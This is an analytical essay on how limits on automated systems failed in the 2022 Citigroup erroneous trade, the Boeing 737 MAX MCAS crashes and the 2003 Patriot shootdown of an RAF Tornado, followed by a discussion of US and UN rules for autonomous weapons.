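The PRA says that orders worth $196 billion were generated in CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, while the FCA says in its press release (2024) that $189 billion went to the algorithm. The figures differ because the regulators count at different points. PTE sent CitiSmart 291 orders worth $196 billion. CitiSmart did not accept seven of them, worth about $7 billion, because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The other 284, worth $189 billion, went on to the algorithm.

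The algorithm divided each order into small pieces and scheduled them over the rest of the day, following that stock's usual trading pattern, so other traders never saw an offer to sell $189 billion of shares. It sold about $100 million a minute, which was fast enough to disturb prices but left time for somebody to intervene.

While the basket was trading, four controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. Most of the suspension alerts concerned how fast orders were generating messages. A basket thousands of times too large produced unusually heavy message traffic, which triggered this control even though it did not measure the basket's value.

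A control on price movements stopped less. It suspended an order if the stock's price moved 15% after the order arrived, and it caught eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile. That was reasonable at the time, since a 5% threshold would have interrupted many orders that clients and traders wanted. But nobody reviewed it again until after the incident, more than two years later. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

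The remaining 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, were free to continue until someone cancelled them. CitiSmart had sent 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each incoming order above $25 million, but the alerts did not block any orders. The team that normally monitored them was on leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. Eight minutes before the order, the team had handed monitoring over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' trades. Staff there were soon answering clients' questions about the falling market. They phoned other desks and searched the newswires for the cause, but did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

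A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader found the error by accident at 09:07, after opening a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. The screen should have shown the desk with a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The earlier warnings had all compared the order with a threshold, whereas the risk screen showed the desk's total position, which the trader could check against the expected figure.

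By then the algorithm had partly filled 283 of the 284 orders. Citigroup lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI Europe index excluding the UK had dropped to just over 4% below its previous close, and several national indices dipped with it for a few minutes.

### Was it only a typing error?

This was arguably an ordinary human mistake that reveals little about limits. The trader typed a number into the wrong box, checked only one of several fields and clicked through two windows. The software then followed its instructions. A more careful trader would have sold $58 million of shares under the same limits.

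The PRA agrees that the trader's input was the immediate cause. But its rules require firms to prevent erroneous orders, which assumes that people will sometimes enter them. It therefore expects order systems to have hard limits that block such errors, and it describes a limit on a basket's total value as the primary control against a wrongly sized basket. The FCA adds that the same limit would also hinder a trader who deliberately entered a huge order to commit a crime, though it stresses that the Citigroup order was a mistake. A hard limit can block an order without anyone knowing why it is wrong, whether the cause is a trader's mistake or, as at Knight Capital, faulty software.

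This reasoning is convincing for an error as large as $444 billion. The London desk very probably never wanted to sell a basket anywhere near that size, so a hard limit would have blocked little or nothing that it did want. Such a limit was also easy to introduce. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on the total value of baskets in London 11 days after the incident, along with a hard volume limit of 95% on the algorithmic route. It had already cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and returned the price trigger to 5%.

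The argument is weaker for smaller errors because the new limit, like most hard limits on size, blocks only orders too large for anyone to want. Suppose a trader wants to sell $500,000 of the same index and types 500,000 into the box for units. The basket is worth about $3.8 billion, which is inside the new limit. The volume limit might block some of the orders, and the soft limits would produce warnings that the trader could dismiss. But a desk that sometimes needs to sell $3.8 billion cannot tell from the total value alone whether a sale of that size is a mistake.

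The case still concerns limits even though the trader made a mistake. The trader's instruction differed from what the trader intended, and the hard limits were loose enough for the system to act on the instruction.

The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was the first time it had enforced its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used PTE since May 2013, the month New York, but not London, got a hard limit on baskets.

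The PRA also took account of its earlier warnings. In August 2020, it had written to firms about the importance of hard and soft limits on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the letter, found weaknesses on all 11 points and drew up 59 remedial actions. It completed much of this work, but when the trader entered the order 13 months after that assessment, Citigroup still had no hard limit in London on the total value of a basket.

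### What the UK and EU rules require

The PRA's rule 2.1 on algorithmic trading and the FCA's rule MAR 7A.3.2 use almost the same words. A firm must have effective controls, suitable to its business, to ensure that its trading systems have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and do not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The PRA's rule 2.2 adds that the firm must test its systems fully and monitor them properly. Like Rule 15c3-5 in the US, these rules let the firm set its own figures.

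The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept when it left the EU, is more specific. Article 15 lists controls that firms must apply before an order goes to market. These include price collars, which block orders outside set price parameters, and maximum values and volumes for each order. Firms must also limit how many messages they send and how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy.

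None of these expressly limits the total value of a basket. The maximum order value comes closest, but it is meant to keep unusually large orders out of an exchange's order book, and Citigroup's algorithm had split its orders into small pieces before they reached the exchange. Firms must also have market and credit risk limits, which can restrict a total, but they have wide discretion over the levels. The regulators faulted Citigroup under the general requirement that limits be appropriate. They could point to the New York desk, where the bank had considered a basket limit appropriate for nine years.

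Citigroup tested the controls in each system separately, but did not follow a simulated order from entry through every system to the exchange. The PRA gives the example of a tester who overrides a soft limit, as a trader might do by mistake, to see what the later systems do with the order. Nobody at Citigroup had tested this. On 2 May, several controls worked as designed, but an order for thousands of times the intended amount still reached the market. An end-to-end test with an oversized basket could have shown how much would get through.

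An earlier incident shows another reason to test the whole chain. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also disabled the router's control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months, until the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. It generated 1,066,493 orders before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first because Citigroup's monitoring relied on alerts from the disabled control.

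EU rules also require firms to check that their systems can handle twice their highest recent trading volume. The check helps guard against overload, but a system can easily pass it and still accept an absurd order.

### Who sets the limits and who reviews them

Citigroup's traders had sometimes changed hard limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases. The bank's policy required a risk committee to approve each change, but the traders did not know this. Some of the increases may have been sensible, but a limit does little to constrain traders if they can raise it whenever they like.

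The FCA found related weaknesses in its 2025 review of trading firms. Most adjusted their pre-trade controls to the type of algorithm and asset, but some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for those controls. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, the FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make the necessary improvements. The review covered firms that trade with their own money, so its findings may not apply to large banks.

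The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024 after what it calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics. This was almost certainly the Citigroup incident, which involved sales in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices often diverged and were not always robust. Its non-binding guidance recommends retesting an algorithm after its risk thresholds change, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

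Under the briefing, which the Dutch regulator AFM also publishes, a limit does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, even if it blocks the order at first. Traders should also not be able to avoid a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The trading, risk and compliance departments should set the threshold together, and risk and compliance should take part in any later change. This gives some protection against a desk that wants a higher limit, but a legitimate order above the limit has to wait for a review, which could be costly in a fast market.

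ESMA also strongly recommends soft limits at lower thresholds. These should alert both the trader and the staff who monitor trading before the order goes out, and overriding one should take active effort, such as re-entering the order details. This would make it harder to dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. It might not have caught the error of 2 May, though, because a trader who believed 58 million was the right number could have typed it into the same box again. A better check would have the trader enter the intended total in dollars, which the system would compare with the value of the orders.

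## The Boeing 737 MAX and a limit on each action but not on the total

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the aircraft's tail surface each time it activated but, as with the $500 cap on each purchase, had not limited the total movement.

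### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), the US regulator that certified the plane, these engines made the control column feel too light in tight turns and near a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. US rules require a heavier pull in those conditions, and the MAX would not have met them without MCAS.

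MCAS supplied the missing force by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser called elevators. They can also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the whole stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the column. MCAS trimmed the nose down, which made the column heavier to pull back. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

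Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives the limit on each activation as 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed, where the same tilt has more effect. The stabiliser has a total range of 17.1 degrees and moved at 0.27 degrees a second under MCAS, so a full activation at low speed took about nine seconds.

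On other 737s, pulling the column back cuts off nose-down trim, so the stabiliser cannot move against the pilot. Boeing intended MCAS to move the stabiliser even while the pilot was pulling back, which this older limit would have forbidden, so Boeing disabled the cutoff while MCAS was active. A pilot who instinctively pulled back then no longer stopped the nose-down trim.

### How the movements added up

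Pilots could use the electric trim switches on the control wheel to interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back, but using them also reset MCAS. If the sensor's angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS activated again and could move the stabiliser by the full limit from its current position.

According to KNKT, this design was based on the assumption that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. If they did, every activation would start from neutral, and the total movement could never exceed that of one activation. But MCAS reset after any use of the switches, however brief. If a pilot reversed only part of the movement, the rest stayed in place and the next activation added to it.

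Let a be the movement in each activation and r the amount the pilot trims back each time, both in degrees. After n activations, before the next correction, the stabiliser is a + (n − 1)(a − r) degrees from its starting point. Suppose it starts with 6 degrees of nose-down travel available and every activation runs to its limit:

| Limit per activation (a) | Pilot trims back (r) | After 1 activation | After 2 | After 3 | Activations to use all 6 degrees |
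|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Never |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 6.0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 17 |

The last row uses 0.6 degrees, the limit Boeing originally chose. If each correction is a quarter of a degree, the stabiliser runs out of travel in about 35 seconds under the 2.5-degree limit and in about two minutes under the 0.6-degree limit, not counting the time the pilot spends trimming. The lower limit gives the crew longer to work out what is happening, but it still doesn't cap the total.

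Real flights were less regular than this, partly because pilots could cut an activation short with the trim switches. On Lion Air 610, the captain held altitude for a time by repeatedly trimming the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The flight recorder shows a force of 103 pounds on the column, and by then the crew could not maintain altitude.

Under the reset rule, even a brief tap on the trim switches allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. If the pilot never touched the switches, MCAS would have activated only once while the false reading persisted, and pilots in Boeing's simulator tests could counter a single activation with the elevators alone.

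### What the regulator had approved

In late 2012, when the limit was still 0.6 degrees, Boeing used a simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", the third most severe of four grades, which means a significant reduction in safety margins. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement and immediately use trim to counter it. Its tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the stall warning or the speed and altitude alerts that the same fault can trigger.

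Boeing raised the limit fourfold, to 2.5 degrees, in March 2016 to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the increase is less alarming than it looks. Boeing tested a mistaken activation at low speed in the simulator and rated it "minor". The limit at high speed had hardly changed, so the overall rating stayed at "major".

KNKT examines two of the hazards that Boeing assessed: a single mistaken activation up to the limit, and a movement lasting three seconds. Neither involves repeated activations. Boeing told the investigators in 2019 that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and follow the standard procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. The crew's reaction was therefore the only limit on the total, and it was at most a soft limit.

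The FAA did not examine MCAS closely. According to a US inspector general's report, summarised by the trade publication AIN (2020), Boeing presented the software as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. Boeing did not send the FAA its formal risk assessments for MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, though its managers said such timing was not unusual. Because Boeing had not rated the risks as catastrophic, its engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

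A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later reviewed the certification. The covering letter to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), says MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing had designed it for high-speed turns and then adapted it for low-speed flight. The letter leaves open whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the possible side effects. The panel did conclude that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Reuters reported that the panel also found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

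The FAA's process for certifying modified aircraft had a weakness similar to that of MCAS. The process requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts of a design that it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this process for the MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The review also found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

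The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, is harsher. It accuses Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and of concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", but KNKT's independent finding that the flight crew manuals contained no information about MCAS supports part of the charge.

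Together, these accounts suggest that the FAA thought it was approving a modest addition to a familiar system, one that would act only in rare manoeuvres and that pilots could easily correct. That was a fair description of a single activation based on a correct sensor reading.

### The faulty sensor and the pilots

Some of the evidence points to causes other than the missing cap. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's sensor, so it read about 21 degrees too high. An engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor the day before the crash and said it had passed the installation test. The investigators could not confirm this, and the photographs he gave them as proof showed a different aircraft. Boeing and US investigators later showed that the test would have detected such an error.

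The crew of the previous flight had the same faulty sensor and the same MCAS activations, and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. The engineer had told them he had just replaced the sensor. But their captain's report did not mention the stall warning or the trim problem. The next crew did not discuss the aircraft's earlier faults before take-off, and when the captain handed control to the first officer, he did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed.

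After the Lion Air crash, the FAA took the safe landing as evidence that an average crew with no warning could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures. It issued an emergency directive that revised the instructions to pilots, and told Boeing to work on the software. Stumo (2020), a critic of the regulator, says in *Statement of Michael Stumo* that the FAA "blamed the pilots" for failing to overcome a system that was then secret.

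The FAA's reasoning was weak even at the time, because one crew's successful recovery didn't show that other crews were likely to recover. Lion Air's pilots also lacked a useful alert, which Boeing had intended every MAX to display when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional indicator that about 20% of airlines had bought. The Ethiopian crash happened four months after the directive, when information about the problem was available to airlines.

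MCAS would not have activated without a false sensor reading, and better maintenance could have prevented the Lion Air crash with MCAS unchanged. But sensors sometimes fail in service, for example when a bird bends the small vane that measures the airflow. A cap on the total would have limited the harm from a false reading, whatever its cause. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, an engineering commentary, similarly argues that Boeing had to change very little to turn MCAS from a hazard into a function that would cause no trouble if triggered wrongly. Maintenance and training mattered, but a cap on the total would probably have been the most dependable protection, because it would not have required anyone to notice the fault.

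### The new limits

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the emergency directive of 2018. The new conditions included pilot training, revised checklists and several changes to MCAS.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. According to the FAA, if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other, so Boeing's statement that MCAS will turn on only if both sensors agree is slightly too simple. A second failure on the same flight could still cause a mistaken activation, though the FAA considers that extremely improbable.

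MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot activate again until the reported angle has fallen well below the threshold. The pilot's trim switches pause MCAS but no longer reset it. If it resumes, it can use only what remains of the original allowance, so the total for each event is at most 2.5 degrees.

A faulty signal that kept rising and falling could still look like a series of separate events, and the resulting stabiliser movements could add up to a large total. The software filters the sensor readings to reduce this risk, and Boeing added a further limit on the stabiliser's position. The software records where the stabiliser was when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser moves too far from there. "Too far" means beyond the point where pilots could still keep the aircraft level with the control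 column, without using the trim switches or turning off the electric trim.

The 2.5-degree limit restricts how much MCAS may do in each activation, and somebody has to work out separately whether that is safe after one activation, after five, or with the aircraft already out of trim. The newer limit, on position, is set so that the pilot can always overcome the system. It applies however the movement builds up, so Boeing did not have to predict every sequence of activations.

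The software still cannot measure whether a pilot can control the aircraft. It compares a position with a limit that engineers chose through analysis and testing. If they chose badly, the software could stay within the limit and leave the pilot unable to control the aircraft. But because the limit's purpose is written down, a regulator can check whether the limit serves it.

Even this limit does not cover a whole flight. The software sets a new reference position after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle of attack that activates MCAS. The reference has to be reset at some point because pilots need to move the stabiliser as speed and weight change, and a fixed reference would eventually disable MCAS unnecessarily. Resetting it this way relies on a crew who have flown normally for several minutes having trimmed the aircraft properly, which is a much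 safer assumption than expecting them to fully correct an unexpected movement within seconds.

The new limits can also stop MCAS from acting when the designers want it to. If the software has disabled MCAS and the aircraft later approaches a stall, the column will feel lighter than the rules require. This drawback seems small, since the FAA found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met its requirements with or without MCAS. Designers can set tight limits on a function that the aircraft can safely fly without, because it is safe to switch that function off whenever there is doubt.

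## Patriot missiles in 2003 and the rules for autonomous weapons

Before dawn on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as the aircraft returned from a mission in Iraq, killing both airmen. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The coalition's commanders did not want to destroy their own aircraft, but the Tornado met every condition for opening fire.

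### How the Tornado matched the criteria

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

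The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

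The criteria were one of eight contributory factors. Another was a fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any signals during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew could not follow the procedure for failed IFF without knowing about the failure, and the board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

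The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the surrounding airspace. The crew had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board also counted the missing codes as a factor, although they would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

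The board also criticised the crew's training and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the IFF failure. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. The board's account is more convincing because IFF equipment sometimes fails, and criteria that treat a missing reply as a sign of hostility make every such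 failure dangerous.

### Why the profile seemed to describe only missiles

Permission to engage anything that matches a profile is a written limit on what a system may do. The commanders wanted the battery to fire at hostile missiles, but the criteria allowed it to fire at any radar track that matched the profile and gave no IFF (identification friend or foe) reply.

Engineers can check that P includes the missiles they know about by running each missile's flight data through the software. If P misses one, they widen the criteria. This makes the battery safer from missiles, but it does not show that P contains only missiles. To show that, they would also have to test the criteria against many friendly aircraft, including some on steep descents and some with broken IFF equipment.

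A commander could still reasonably believe that P contained only missiles. The category name, the rules of engagement and the symbol on the screen all used the term "anti-radiation missile", and IFF was supposed to exclude friendly aircraft. Patriot was also not assigned to shoot down aircraft in this war. Its role was to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the public summary of a Patriot study by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon.

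The overlap was more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Suppose the software correctly identifies all nine missiles and mistakes one flight in 20,000 for a missile. About two of its 11 targets, or 18%, are then friendly aircraft. If the enemy fires 900 missiles and the error rate stays the same, the friendly share is about 0.2%. Criteria that seem excellent in planning for a heavy missile attack could therefore perform badly in a war with few missiles and many friendly flights.

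The calculation is only an illustration, since many flights never passed near a battery and several batteries could track the same aircraft. But its result matches the record. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war involved friendly aircraft, a rate it calls unacceptable.

The second friendly aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot also died. The software had classified it as a ballistic missile, so tightening only the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented both losses. According to the US Army, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery in a third incident, without hurting anyone. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system, so pilots can evidently misidentify friendly forces too.

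The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which a heavy missile attack would require but which did not suit this war. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

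Giving operators more control is sensible, but the Tornado's case shows that it may not be enough, because a human crew did decide to fire. Like the pilots who were supposed to correct MCAS, the crew members were the last safeguard and had little time and a misleading display. Patriot officers had also trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

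### The duty to stop or ask

The US Department of Defense issued its first general policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which probably include a Patriot battery whose crew decides when to fire. Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

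One clause of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing, training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

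The Department of Defense's 2012 text included the same duty to stop or ask, but time was the only constraint it listed. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the 2023 text also weakened the standard of proof. The measures once had to "ensure" that a system behaved this way, but now they only have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in battle, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

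The clause requires the limits on time and area to fit what the commander and operator intend, and a reviewer can check whether they do. It also allows the system to request input instead of proceeding or refusing.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy enemy radars within a 10-kilometre square over the next 30 minutes. At minute 29, the drone finds a radar three minutes away. With only a hard time limit, it must abandon the attack. Under the directive, it can request the extra minutes from the operator. Because a person can approve an action that is intended but forbidden, tight limits obstruct the mission less. The commander may then be willing to set a limit of 30 minutes where an hour would otherwise have seemed necessary.

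Suppose that at minute ten the drone finds the radar of a civilian airport, whose signal matches the target profile. The drone is also inside the square and has time left, so it attacks without requesting confirmation from its operator. If the trigger for requesting confirmation uses the same measurements as the limits, the drone requests it only for actions that the limits would have blocked anyway, and never for an action that is permitted but unintended.

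To recognize its mistake about the airport, the drone would need some other sign that it was acting outside the commander's intent, and the clause does not define one. Designers could program it to ask an operator when its classification is uncertain, when two sensors disagree, or when it finds 12 radars where the commander expected two. These checks would help in some cases, but each is another measurable limit that somebody has to think of beforehand, and a drone that misclassifies an airport with high confidence gives no sign of uncertainty.

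The directive refers to the intentions of both commanders and operators, which can differ. The Patriot crew meant to fire at the track on their screen, and their missile hit it, so in that narrow sense the engagement matched the operators' intentions. It went against the commanders' intentions, and also against the crew's if their aim is described as hitting a missile. The clause does not specify which description of the crew's aim applies.

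Asking also requires someone who can answer. Researchers have measured how much it helps when AI agents ask their principals, but the Tornado's case shows that a principal with wrong information can give the wrong answer. If the Patriot software had asked its crew whether to proceed, the crew would very likely have said yes, because it saw the same wrong symbol. Battalion headquarters might have had better information, but the battery could reach it only through a relayed radio link. An enemy can also jam a link. And if the drone asks about every doubtful signal, its operator may start approving requests as automatically as Citigroup's traders dismissed warnings.

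Stopping an automated system can be riskier than switching off MCAS. If a Patriot battery holds its fire against a real anti-radiation missile, the missile may destroy the battery and kill its crew. The right default depends on whether firing wrongly or failing to fire would do more harm, and in self-defence either mistake can kill people within a minute.

The directive also calls for safety engineering, protection against tampering and cyberattack, and suitable controls and displays to reduce the risk of an "unintended engagement" (DefenseScoop, 2023). Better displays might well have helped the Patriot crew, but protection against tampering would not have, since nobody had interfered with the system.

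Critics see the directive as too permissive. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit the use of waivers. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which examined the directive with Human Rights Watch, argues that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. This criticism is partly fair, because the directive offers a route to approval. But realistic testing and review probably make a weapon less likely to attack the wrong target.

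The policy may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to a Bloomberg story that Formosa Deportiva ran as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also covers a separate targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

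### Limits in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) has worked on draft rules, and its *Rolling text* (2025) gives the provisional wording as of December 2025. The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, so it probably wouldn't cover a Patriot battery whose crew decides to fire.

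The approach under discussion combines limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and scale with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Tornado case is a useful test of each element, whether or not the eventual rules would cover it.

| Element | Possible rule for the Patriot battery | Would it have prevented the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fire only at hostile missiles | No, because the software had classified the Tornado as one |
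| Duration | Fire only during a declared missile alert | Only if no alert was in force |
| Area | Do not fire into corridors reserved for returning aircraft | Yes, if the Tornado was in a corridor |
| Scale | Fire no more than a set number of missiles before a review | No, because one missile was enough |
| Human judgement | Fire only when the crew decide to | No, because they did decide to |

The area limit works best because it does not depend on identifying the target. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason, among other protective measures. An enemy missile that flies down a corridor is also safe from the battery, but the enemy would have to know where the corridor is, and commanders can move it.

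### Fixed limits or human judgement

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants some limits fixed for every user. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and letting the others attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. That would exclude a school building, which becomes a military objective only if troops use it, something a sensor may not be able to detect.

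WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, on why people should be protected this way. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and she doubts that machines can understand the contextual signals as a human does. If she is right, no profile of an enemy soldier can match what the law allows, because the weapon cannot reliably detect whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A ban on targeting people avoids this problem by ruling out such profiles.

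Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also want binding prohibitions and controls. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of indiscriminate attacks and less accountability for unlawful ones. Fixed limits help with accountability because an investigator can compare an attack with a rule that existed beforehand, whereas it is much harder to prove that a commander's judgement was inadequate.

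The United States is the main supporter of a standard based on judgement. Its directive calls for appropriate levels of judgement and leaves commanders to choose the limits. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the United States and Russia also argue that existing law is sufficient. That law already relies heavily on judgement. An attacker must weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take feasible precautions, and the result depends on circumstances. An area of ten square kilometres may be reasonable at sea but reckless in a city, so a treaty that set one limit for both would either block useful defences at sea or allow too much in the city.

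This is a good argument against universal figures for time and area, but a weaker one against the ICRC's limits on targets, which do not require anyone to choose a figure. A drawback of those limits is that they would forbid an autonomous attack on a civilian lorry that soldiers were using to carry ammunition, even though a commander could lawfully order an attack on it. The limits would not have saved the Tornado either, because the battery had misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and missiles are military by nature.

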